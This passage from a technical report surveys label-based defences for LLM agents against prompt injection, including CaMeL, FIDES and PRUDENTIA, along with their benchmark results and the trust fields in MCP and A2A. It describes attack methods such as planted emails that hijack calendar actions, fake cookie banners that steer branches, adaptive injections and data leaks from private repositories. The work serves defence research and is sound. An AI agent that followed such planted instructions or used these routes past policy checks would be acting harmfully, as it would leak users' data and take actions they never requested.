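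Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without constrained decoding because most tasks in the benchmark did not need it. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against the type order.

### Checking the mail for a meeting request

Costa and colleagues show how the parts work together in a task where the agent is asked to read the latest three emails, check whether any contains a meeting request, and create the calendar event if one does.

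1. The model calls the mail tool. The program stores the text of the emails in a variable, and the context stays trusted.
2. The model asks the quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, with yes or no as the only possible answers. The program stores the answer in a second variable.
3. The model inspects that answer. The context label is now untrusted, but with the type yes/no. If the answer is no, the task ends here.
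4. If the answer is yes, the model sends the quarantined model another query, this time for the details of the event in the form that the calendar tool expects. The program stores the reply, and the planning model does not read it.
5. The model calls the calendar tool and passes it the stored details.

The trusted action rule, applied strictly, would refuse step 5 because the decision depends on information from an untrusted email. Costa and colleagues argue that a single yes or no is unlikely to hijack the agent, so a looser policy can allow the call. If the model had read the emails directly at step 2, its context would contain free text from strangers, and even the looser policy would refuse the call.

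An attacker who can email the user still has some influence. A planted message could create an event nobody wants, hide a real request, or change the time and the guests. It could also tell the quarantined model to copy a passage from another email into the event's description and invite an outsider. Endorsing the yes/no decision to create the event doesn't prevent this, because that decision was legitimate. The permitted flow rule does catch it, since the outsider is not among the permitted readers of the copied email.

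### What each planner must know in advance

Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of actions will complete it whatever the data turns out to be. Formally, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the agent's tools hold the data d, and let D be all the data they might hold. The task is data independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

so that at least one sequence appears in every set. Sending three emails to a colleague is data independent, and so is sending a summary of them, if a quarantined model writes the summary. The meeting task is *data dependent*, because the right actions differ according to what the emails say. On the AgentDojo benchmark, Costa and colleagues classed 5 per cent of the office tasks and 10 per cent of the travel tasks as data dependent, but about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks.

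CaMeL can also handle the meeting request, using a program with a line like "if there is a request, create the event". Kolluri and colleagues write that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which is true of the program's text but not of the path taken through it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states more precisely that untrusted data may affect which existing branches the interpreter takes but cannot add a new one.

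| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| What the planning model sees | The request and the tool descriptions | Also any result that would not raise the context label, the names of variables, and whatever it chooses to inspect |
| When it plans | Once, before any tool runs | Again after every result |
| What it must foresee | Every branch the task may need, and the format of each tool's results | Only the next step |
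| What it can do about a surprise | Follow a fallback that is already in the program | Plan a new step, or read the text and accept a higher context label |
| Effect of untrusted data on the plan | Selects among written branches | Selects among short answers, unless the model inspects free text |

The difference in planning also affects token use. Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step.

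Neither design can safely carry out a request like "do whatever is on today's to-do list" if strangers can write to the list. The steps are in the untrusted text, so a CaMeL planner has nothing to write a program from. A FIDES planner can read the list, but the policy will then block any consequential actions it lists. If the possible jobs are few and known, the quarantined model can choose one from a fixed set, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. This makes the task less open-ended and safer. Foerster and colleagues regard the remaining cases as a fundamental limit of separating planning from data.

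### Longer programs, checked before they run

An agent that uses a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks normally looks at the screen before every action, which makes planning in advance seem especially hard. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write the entire program before seeing the screen, with a branch for each state the screen might be in. At each branch, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, and a second quarantined query compares the description with a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is showing. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback code that never ran. With strong planning models, the agent kept up to 57 per cent of its undefended performance. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks often depend less on data than they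 appear to.

More branches also give an attacker more paths to steer the agent into, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The program has a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the fake one and lands on the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies do little to prevent this. Although a policy can check a call to send an email, a pair of screen coordinates doesn't show what a click will do.

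Planning in advance also requires a capable planner. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that writes five plans, each with a different strategy, and merges them into one program. This approach raised the number of tasks completed at the first attempt from 78 to 105 out of 361. Small models may fail to produce even one plan. *CapLite* (2026) reports a Slack task, with no attack, on which CaMeL with Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls and never ran a tool. With Granite-4.2-8B, the model returned no code.

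Software can check a complete program before any of it runs, but CaMeL checks each call only when the interpreter reaches it. Suppose a company's security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the program leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects the omission only at the last step, after a long and expensive analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a diagram of states, and a model checker searches every path through it for violations. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole run, such as a requirement to close every ticket that the agent opens, which is hard to express as a check on a single call. The model checker rejects some safe programs because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

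When the checker finds a bad path, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model and asks for a repair. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also checks the whole plan first, but it calls the planning model once per request and stops if the plan fails. They object that feedback would let the planning model keep reworking an unsafe plan until the checker accepted it. That worry matters most if the policies are incomplete. If the policies cover everything their authors care about, a plan that passes on the fifth attempt is as safe as one that passes on the first. CaMeLoT's feedback also comes before any tool has run, so it contains nothing from an email or a web page.

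SPA is also stricter than FIDES about yes/no answers. It extends the label of a condition to the steps that depend on it, so in the meeting task an untrusted "yes" would make the step that creates the calendar event untrusted. Turning on SPA's stricter checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent.

CaMeL and FIDES trust tool descriptions, which the planning model has to read. SPA has an optional mode for users who do not trust them. In this mode, the planning model sees only the request and plans with imaginary tools that would suit it. The software then looks for installed tools that match, and the task fails if it finds none.

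### Disposable readers and vouching users

FIDES's quarantined model can only answer questions about text that the agent has already fetched. Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, has a temporary copy of the whole agent, including its tools, handle the untrusted data. In their example, a support agent processes a report on a public issue tracker. Before anything untrusted arrives, the agent fixes the form of the answer as a ticket number, a severity and a component, the last two chosen from fixed lists. The copy then opens the page, which raises its own context label, and returns the three values. The software discards the rest of the copy's conversation, and the original agent continues.

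The copy starts with the original's context label, because otherwise an agent could strip the label from private data by handing the data to a copy. Discarding the copy does not undo its actions, such as sending an email. The company that deploys the system also has to decide explicitly that the three returned values count as trusted.

The latest version of FIDES hides untrusted data by default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it as an experimental part of the company's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers can switch the hiding off, so that the main model reads the original text instead of summaries and the second model doesn't have to run. The policy checks on tool calls still apply.

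Kolluri and colleagues observe that the planning model in earlier designs is not given the policies, so it needlessly attempts calls that violate them. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by showing the model its own context label and the policy of every tool. Before the model reads a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, it must get approval ten times. If the user endorses the email, the agent can read it without raising the context label and do all ten tasks after asking once. When the agent only needs to read the email and will not act afterwards, it can skip the question and accept the higher label. PRUDENTIA has no equivalent for private data. Whether it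 is right to release such data depends heavily on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues consider approval of a particular call a better fit.

Endorsement lets an agent carry out an emailed to-do list where CaMeL and FIDES would stop, but it requires a broader judgement from the user. The user vouches for the whole email at once, instead of seeing each action before it happens as they would when approving calls one by one. If an attacker has added an item to the list, the policy engine will treat that item as trusted along with the rest.

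## What have tests of label-based agents shown?

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, which gives agents user tasks and plants attacks in the data they read. Small programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded. Agents that enforce label policies have stopped almost every attack, but they also complete fewer user tasks. The size of that drop depends heavily on the design and the model.

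### FIDES against the benchmark's attacks

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES in AgentDojo's four environments, one of which is an office suite called "workspace". Together the environments contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or finding a hotel, and 36 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as getting the agent to send the attacker money. They paired each user task with every injection task from the same environment. They used the attack wording that had worked best against GPT-4o, and this wording relies on the attacker knowing the agent's tools. They ran most tests with GPT-4o and some with o1, and averaged the results over five runs.

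The basic agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. Of these, 60 were in Slack, which has 105 possible pairings according to *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Tool filtering, in which the model discards the tools it won't need before it starts, cut the total to 20. FIDES without policy checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening a hidden variable and acting on its contents. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded, even against the basic agent.

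Costa and colleagues corrected these totals by hand, removing recorded successes that they did not consider real injections. Before the correction, AgentDojo's own programs had recorded 160 successes against the basic agent and three against FIDES with policies on. In some of the removed cases, the policy had blocked the harmful call, but AgentDojo had counted the request for it as a success. In others, the attack had changed only the agent's answer, like the planted travel recommendation described earlier.

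They also excluded actions that their policy allows, such as creating a calendar event with no guests, or posting a Slack message that contains no links and that everyone in the channel may read. In those cases the attacker got what the injection asked for. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy. A team that objects to strangers posting in its channel through a colleague's agent would need a stricter policy, and its agents would probably complete fewer tasks.

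### The cost in completed tasks

The checks alone stopped the attacks, so the case for FIDES depends on how many user tasks an agent can still complete under them. The table gives the percentage completed with policies on and no attacks.

| Environment | Basic agent, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic agent, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
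| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |
| Average | 41.9 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

The basic agent does better than FIDES on the travel tasks because the policy still allows it to use most of the tools after it has read the hotel reviews. FIDES hides the reviews and has to question a quarantined model about them in 90 per cent of the travel tasks. GPT-4o often did this badly, for example by mixing up variable names. The gap between the two agents was 32 points with GPT-4o and 7 with o1.

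In banking, many of the failures are deliberate, because FIDES, like the basic agent, has to open a file to learn what to do. One task tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file of landlord's notices precisely, and another tells it to update the user's account details from a file about a change of address.

Costa and colleagues also measured how much hiding data reduces task completion when no policy is in force. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 60.6 per cent of tasks with GPT-4o, against 84.3 per cent for the basic agent, and 77.6 per cent with o1, against 84.0 per cent. The paper gives the o1 loss as 6.3 per cent in its introduction and the GPT-4o loss as 23.7 per cent in a later section, but both are differences in percentage points. The loss depends on how well the model handles variables, so it shrinks as models improve.

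Someone replacing an undefended agent would face the combined losses from the hiding and the policies. On the same averages, FIDES with checks scored 34 points lower than the basic agent without checks with GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1. The policies accounted for about 17 of the 23 points.

### Labels taken from the attacks

AgentDojo's data has no labels, so the experimenters had to add them. They based the confidentiality labels on the tasks themselves, treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's injection tasks plants text in it, and as trusted otherwise. If any attack used the body of an email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted.

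The labels were correct because the experimenters already knew where every attack would be, which is the main limit on the result. A company labelling its own mailbox and databases would not know this. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, FIDES will put that field into the conversation, the context label will stay low, and the policy engine will allow whatever the planted text leads the model to do. The tests show that the checks work when the labels are right, but they don't measure how often the labels would be right in practice.

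A company's agent could finish more or fewer tasks than the agent in the experiment, depending on which data the company trusts. A cautious company might distrust fields that no attack in AgentDojo uses, and its agent would then finish fewer. But Costa and colleagues point out that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so a company could trust some emails that the experiment treated as hostile, and its agent might finish more.

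### What the scores leave out

The tested version of the trusted action rule checked only the label on the decision to call a tool, not the labels on the arguments. FIDES could therefore pay a bill without reading it, by passing along an account number that the quarantined model had copied from the file. This helps it finish banking tasks, but a bill with a false account number would also pass the check. AgentDojo's standard attacks consist of instructions, so they do not test this.

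*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data. With GPT-5.2 as the model, 23.1 per cent of them succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies, and none succeeded in a strict mode that also tracks implicit flows.

AgentDojo can also overcount completed tasks. Costa and colleagues tested an agent that hides all untrusted data in variables that it can never read. With GPT-4o and policies enabled, it completed about 46 per cent of tasks on average, four points behind FIDES. It completed some of them by guessing. When the user asked how much a New Year's gift had cost, the agent could not see the payment descriptions, so it gave the amount of the only payment on 1 January. Some tasks also count as completed if the agent does nothing. With o1, the same agent averaged 20 per cent and FIDES averaged 61, so the comparison with GPT-4o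 probably understates what FIDES adds.

### CaMeL and attackers who adapt

The CaMeL scores here come from other teams that ran its published code. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports that CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks in the full benchmark and completed 29 of the 97 user tasks, while the competing system completed 59.

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models against an adaptive attacker. In their benchmark, AutoDojo, a language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds, with only the success rate as feedback. They left out the workspace environment, where agents often failed even without a defence, and ran each test once. The table gives percentages for the other three environments.

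| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Adaptive attacks succeeding, no defence | Adaptive attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 16.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Adapting the attacks greatly weakened defences that try to recognise them. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect injected instructions, stopped all the benchmark's standard attacks but let through 28 per cent of the revised ones with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL's results barely changed. Its few failures were all in the travel environment, which includes the attack that only plants a recommendation, so some of them may not have involved harmful action.

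Rewording an injection is a weak test of CaMeL, though, because its checks don't depend on wording. An attacker who understood the design would change the data or the page layout instead. Foerster and colleagues did this with the fake cookie banner described earlier, and the attack still worked after they added redundant checks of the screen.

CaMeL's effect on task completion differs between environments. With GPT-5.4-mini, it completed 70 per cent of the travel tasks, the same as the undefended agent, but 43 per cent of the Slack tasks, where the undefended agent completed 95 per cent. This fits with how Costa and colleagues classify the tasks, with far more data-dependent ones in Slack than in travel.

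The tradeoff between security and task completion looks worst for models that already resist attacks well. With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 1.3 points and the share of completed tasks by 30 points. That seems a poor tradeoff for an agent that drafts travel plans, but it might be acceptable for one that can make payments, because an attacker can try many more times than a benchmark does.

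CaMeL's developers might object that their system is sensitive to its setup. Its planner has to know each tool's output format in advance, and AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not include it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the formats to every description before CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks, and they note that the original CaMeL tests needed the same addition.

CaMeL's policies also have to suit each environment. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of more open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. Several defences that do well on AgentDojo complete far fewer tasks on AgentDyn. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks with any model. They did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because it would have needed extensive new policies.

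Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE, a system with the same lead author as AutoDojo. ROPE tracks only the origin of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. It recovered most of the tasks that CaMeL lost, but its attack success rate was higher than CaMeL's near-zero rate. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, ROPE completed 59.6 per cent of tasks, more than twice CaMeL's share, and 4.4 per cent of adaptive attacks succeeded. On AgentDyn it completed 43.3 per cent, close to the undefended agent's 46.7, and cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1 to 2.9 per cent.

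Girrens and Wang found a drop in completed tasks closer to CaMeL's. They extended AgentDojo to series of requests, in which an attack that the agent stores during one request can take effect during a later one. With SPA's label checks on, 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent. Most of the drop came from legitimate plans that passed untrusted tool output to an action that required trusted input.

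### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to label-based agents. Commercial agents normally ask the user before any consequential action. An "undefended" agent that completes 84 per cent of its tasks would therefore do so with a person approving each step, while the label-based agent beside it has to work alone. They propose counting the requests for approval and measuring

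TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k requests for approval ÷ all tasks

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 covers tasks that the agent finishes without help, and TCR@∞ allows any number of requests. The next table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The basic agent asks before every consequential call, and the others ask only when a call fails the policy check. PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, can also ask the user to endorse data.

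| Agent | Requests in completed tasks | TCR@0 (%) | TCR@1 (%) | TCR@∞ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52.0 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| Basic with labels | 40.4 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 72.3 |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| PRUDENTIA | 7.3 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

PRUDENTIA working alone completed as many tasks as the basic agent did with unlimited approvals, and its labels spared the user most of the interruptions.

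The improvement needed both a newer model and a policy-aware agent. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised FIDES's TCR@0 only from 50.3 to 57.1 per cent, but raised PRUDENTIA's from 42.5 to 72.7 per cent. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES, so its extra planning helps only if the model can use it.

The number of requests can mislead because it covers only completed tasks. With GPT-4o, FIDES made just 7.8 requests, but it also completed fewer tasks than the basic agent (56.3 per cent against 72.2). An endorsement also counts the same as an approval, although it requires more of the user.

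No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every call that came from an attack. They acknowledge that people tire of prompts and leave the design of better ones to future work. The experiment did not measure whether users read seven requests more carefully than fifty, though they may well do so.

The planning also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.4 US cents for the basic agent with labels, 1.5 for FIDES and 3.9 for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

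They also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent uses a browser to work with simulated copies of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. Text that attackers planted in posts and issues diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. It never diverted PRUDENTIA, which never asked for approval. But the user's request was always to comment on a post or upvote it, and an agent can do either without reading what strangers have written, so hiding that text from PRUDENTIA did not hinder it.

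The labels in that test followed a simpler rule than those for AgentDojo. Everything the site's users had written was labeled untrusted, and the site's own buttons and menus were labeled trusted. Kolluri and colleagues could apply this rule without knowing where the attacks were, because the page's structure showed which parts came from users.

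## What do agent protocols say about trust today, and what has been proposed?

In most of those tests, the experimenters could label the data because they controlled the simulated mailboxes and bank accounts. An agent that uses other people's servers can rely only on what those servers send. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach several kinds of metadata to its tools and to the data it returns, but it has no standard field for how far to trust a result or who may read it. The Agent2Agent protocol, which connects agents to one another, also lacks these fields. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI drafted labels for MCP in November 2025, but a year later the maintainers had not accepted them.

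### Four hints in a tool's definition

When a client connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, description and parameters. Since March 2025, the definition can also contain tool annotations, which are a display title and four true-or-false hints about how the tool behaves.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value if the server gives none | What a client might do if it is true |
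|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

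By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations may delete things, is unsafe to call twice and reaches outside systems. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog notes that many servers supply no annotations, and that clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which server authors skip annotations because most clients ignore them, and client developers ignore annotations because most servers leave them out.

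A server can also deliberately mislabel a tool, for instance by marking one that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page therefore includes the rule that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". Developers have argued from the start about how useful a hint is if the client can't rely on it. The specification lets each client decide which servers to trust, and most clients trust any server the user has installed.

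Clients that use the hints mainly use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. According to Dumbris, Copilot in the VS Code editor asks before running any tool not marked read-only. ChatGPT's developer mode puts a "READ" or "WRITE" badge on each tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs tools marked read-only in parallel to save time. About 17 per cent of users of GitHub's server turn on a mode that offers only read-only tools.

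The hints are a poor basis for controlling where data goes. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, points out that a read-only tool confined to the local machine can still read passwords, and no hint would reveal this. A read-only tool can also send data out in the URL of a web page it fetches, and a client that automatically approves all read-only tools will allow the request. Dumbris adds that openWorldHint doesn't distinguish a tool that reads a public forum, which can bring in an attacker's instructions, from one that posts to the forum, which can leak data.

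The hints also describe the tool rather than the particular result, so a tool that reads files from both public and private repositories has the same hints for both.

### What comes back with a result

Suppose an agent asks GitHub's server for an issue. Simplified, the result looks like this:

```
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Issue 1: the map does not load" }
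  ],
  "isError": false
}
```

A file from a private repository would come back in the same form. The first field shows that the call has finished, and the last shows that it didn't fail. Neither field records who could have written the text or who may read it.

The server can attach three optional annotations to each item of content:

- `audience` takes the values "user", "assistant" or both. It looks like a list of permitted readers, but it only suggests whether to show the item to the person or give it to the model. It can't distinguish Priya from Marco.
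- `priority` is a number up to 1 for how important the item is. A planted instruction can have a priority of 1.
- `lastModified` is the date of the last change. It doesn't identify who made the change.

The July 2026 version added `cacheScope`, a field that looks even more like a confidentiality label. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the list of differences from the previous version, describes its two values, "public" and "private", which control whether a shared intermediary, such as a gateway serving many users, may keep a copy of a response. The gateway shouldn't store a private response for reuse by others, but the field doesn't limit what the agent may do with the data. It applies only to lists of tools and similar items and to resources, which are files and other data that a client reads directly, and not to the results of tool calls.

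Structured results offer some indirect help. A tool's definition can include a schema for its output, for example one specifying that a weather report contains a numeric temperature and a text description of conditions. A client that follows FIDES's type order could treat the number as less dangerous than the text, although an attacker may still have chosen the number.

The specification relies mainly on servers and users to handle untrusted output. Servers must "sanitize" what their tools return, and clients should ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them what a tool is about to send. These precautions are useful, but they don't give a policy engine any information about where the data came from.

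### `_meta` and extensions

MCP requests, results and tool definitions can also contain `_meta`, a field for metadata that the protocol's designers did not anticipate. To prevent name clashes, developers start each key with a prefix they control, as in `com.example/my-field`.

Since July 2026, each request's `_meta` must contain the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and each result's `_meta` should identify the server. The server's name is weak evidence of provenance because the server chooses it, and under the specification, clients should not rely on it to tell servers apart. A client's own record of which connection delivered the result is better evidence.

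The Model Context Protocol also reserves three `_meta` keys for tracing. SEP-414 documents them and mentions an equivalent change for the Agent Client Protocol, which links code editors to coding agents. Tracing helps engineers follow a request across systems when something goes wrong. It records which call led to which, but not whether the returned text came from an untrusted source.

A developer can already put a trust label in `_meta`, as the Microsoft and GitHub prototypes do. But a client that doesn't recognize a key will ignore it, so the label helps only if the client and server developers have agreed on its meaning.

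Extensions make such agreements formal. In the July 2026 version, clients and servers can each list the optional extensions they support. The official ones cover long-running tasks, interactive interfaces, skills, events and server discovery, and none concerns the trust or sensitivity of data. A labelling extension would at least make missing labels meaningful. Today a client can't infer anything from a missing label, but if the server had declared that it labels its results, a result without one would be a sign that something is wrong.

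### Agent2Agent

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers give each other work. A travel agent acting for Alex could use it to ask a hotel chain's agent for a room. Version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

Labels matter at least as much between two agents as between an agent and a tool. A2A is meant to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans, memory or tools to one another. Alex's agent therefore can't tell whether the hotel's agent took a sentence from the company's own database or from a guest's review, unless the message includes that information.

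Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields of the A2A protocol. A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. Messages, parts and artifacts (A2A's name for task outputs) all have a free-form metadata field, so a sender could put each paragraph in its own part and label it separately. But the protocol defines no metadata keys for trust, sensitivity or origin, so two agents have no shared vocabulary for these labels.

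A message has a required field for its sender's role, "user" or "agent", which shows only the direction the message travelled. Alex's agent sends its messages in the user role even when passing on something it read on a stranger's web page, so a receiving agent can't infer from the role that Alex wrote the words.

A2A's extensions are better suited to labels than its basic fields. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, which can list extensions and mark any of them as required. Clients must understand and comply with any required extension. An agent that shares confidential data could in principle refuse clients that don't support its labels, although it couldn't check what they did with the data afterwards.

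Developers have so far used A2A extensions for purposes other than labelling messages. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes extensions for tracing a workflow, checking identity between agents and reporting how quickly a voice agent responds. *Extensions in A2A* suggests publishing details of an agent's compliance with the EU's privacy law, which would describe the agent rather than its messages.

Most proposals for protecting data in A2A concern permissions. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) recommends explicit consent, narrower permissions and short-lived access tokens. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source project AGNTCY, points out that A2A tasks don't declare their intent, so policies have to rely on tool names, and suggests an extension for declaring it. These measures control whether an agent may make a call, but they don't track the data the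 call returns.

*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a draft submitted by an individual, comes closer to a confidentiality label. It defines an A2A extension that wraps data in a signed envelope with a stated purpose and an optional expiry time. The receiver must check the signature, reject expired or repeated messages, and enforce the purpose. The draft acknowledges that a receiver that doesn't follow these rules can decrypt the message and use it for anything.

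Chapman's envelope limits what the data may be used for, whereas a reader set limits who may have it. The envelope does less for integrity, because its signature proves which agent sent a statement but would still be valid if that agent had copied the statement from an attacker's email.

### The MCP proposals and where they stand

The maintainers of MCP consider changes through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). A SEP has the status "proposal" until a maintainer agrees to sponsor it, and then it becomes a draft. It may later become accepted and then final. Six SEPs are relevant to labels.

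| SEP | What it would add | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| 1487 | trustedHint | Proposal, March 2026 |
| 1560 | secretHint | Proposal, March 2026 |
| 1561 | unsafeOutputHint | Proposal, March 2026 |
| 1862 | Tool resolution: hints for one particular call | Draft, April 2026 |
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity labels on data | Draft, April 2026 |
| 1984 | A broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft, April 2026 |

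None of the six was among the accepted and final SEPs in the Model Context Protocol index of 26 November 2026.

SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561 would each add one hint to a tool's definition. Going by their names, secretHint marks a tool that handles secrets, and unsafeOutputHint marks one whose output could contain hostile text. Those are two parts of the lethal trifecta that the existing hints omit or blur. The purpose of trustedHint is less obvious, because clients aren't supposed to believe hints from servers they don't already trust. It would make sense mainly for a trusted server that offers both a company database and a web search, where the hint would let the client distinguish them.

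An earlier proposal, SEP-1075, had similar annotations called `reads_private_data` and `sees_untrusted_content`. Dumbris describes a March 2026 discussion of an `egressHint` for tools that can send data out, which would separate the two risks that `openWorldHint` combines.

SEP-1984 is broader than these. Jonathan Hefner, one of the maintainers, could not see from an early draft exactly how a client would behave differently if it received the annotations. That objection became the first of the maintainers' questions for judging new annotations, which are discussed below.

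#### Tool resolution

One set of hints currently has to cover every use of a tool. *SEP-1862*, by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a file manager that can both read and delete. Its definition has to declare it destructive, so a client asks the user for confirmation even when the agent only wants to read. The SEP proposes tool resolution, in which the client sends the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before the call, and the server returns the definition with hints for that particular call.

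Morrow had run into the same problem with GitHub's permissions. A tool that can read any repository has to request access to private ones, even when the user only wants public code. Resolution would let the server return a separate answer for each repository.

The step reduces privacy, because the client has to disclose the arguments to get the answer. If an agent is about to post a confidential sales figure, the server has the figure as soon as the client asks whether the call is destructive. A client that enforces the permitted flow rule would need to check the arguments before resolving the tool as well as before calling it. Connor Peet of Microsoft also objected that the returned definition repeats the tool's parameters, and if they differed from the original ones, the arguments the client had just sent might no longer be valid.

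### SEP-1913 puts labels on data

SEP-1913, "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations", is the proposal closest to information-flow control. Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote it in response to gaps their companies had found while running MCP in production. Morrow's first version, dated 27 November 2025, defines five annotations that a server could attach to a result. *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by gyorgy, lists the possible values of sensitiveHint, and Dumbris describes the rules for combining labels.

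| Annotation | What it records | What happens when the agent reads more data |
|---|---|---|
| sensitiveHint | Low, medium or high sensitivity | The session keeps the highest level so far |
| privateHint | The data is private | Stays true once any result is private |
| openWorldHint | The data comes from outside | Stays true once any result comes from outside |
| maliciousActivityHint | The data shows signs of an attack | Stays true once any result shows such signs |
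| attribution | Where the data came from | New sources join the list |

These rules are joins, though the proposal doesn't call them that. Taking the higher of two levels is the join of a three-value lattice, and keeping a flag true once it becomes true is the join of a two-value lattice. The growing list of sources works like the set of possible writers in Costa and colleagues' integrity labels. A client that followed the rules would be keeping a context label.

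A server could also label each item in a result separately. A mailbox search may return a colleague's message next to a stranger's, and a single label for the whole list would mark both as untrusted. With separate labels, a client built like FIDES could show the model the colleague's message and keep the stranger's in a variable.

A client could also attach labels to its requests. This has mattered more since July 2026, when requests became self-contained. A server that stores a file for an agent has no record of what the agent has read. If the request carried the session's labels, the server could reject the file or save the labels with it and pass them to the next agent that opens it.

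#### The GitHub attack with labels

Suppose GitHub's server had returned these annotations in the Invariant Labs demonstration, and the client had applied gyorgy's example policy, which forbids sending private data to open-world tools.

| Step | Label on the result | Label on the session |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an issue in the public repository | From outside | From outside |
| The agent reads files in a private repository | Private, medium sensitivity | From outside, private, medium sensitivity |
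| The agent tries to open a pull request in the public repository | No result yet | The client blocks the call or asks the user |

The label on the private files would have let the client stop the leak without recognising the planted instructions. If the agent had been about to delete a repository, the policy would not have applied, and the client would have needed a rule that used the "from outside" flag.

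Like any context label, this one also inconveniences honest users. A programmer who wants the agent to publish a fix written in a private repository would have to approve the call or start a new session.

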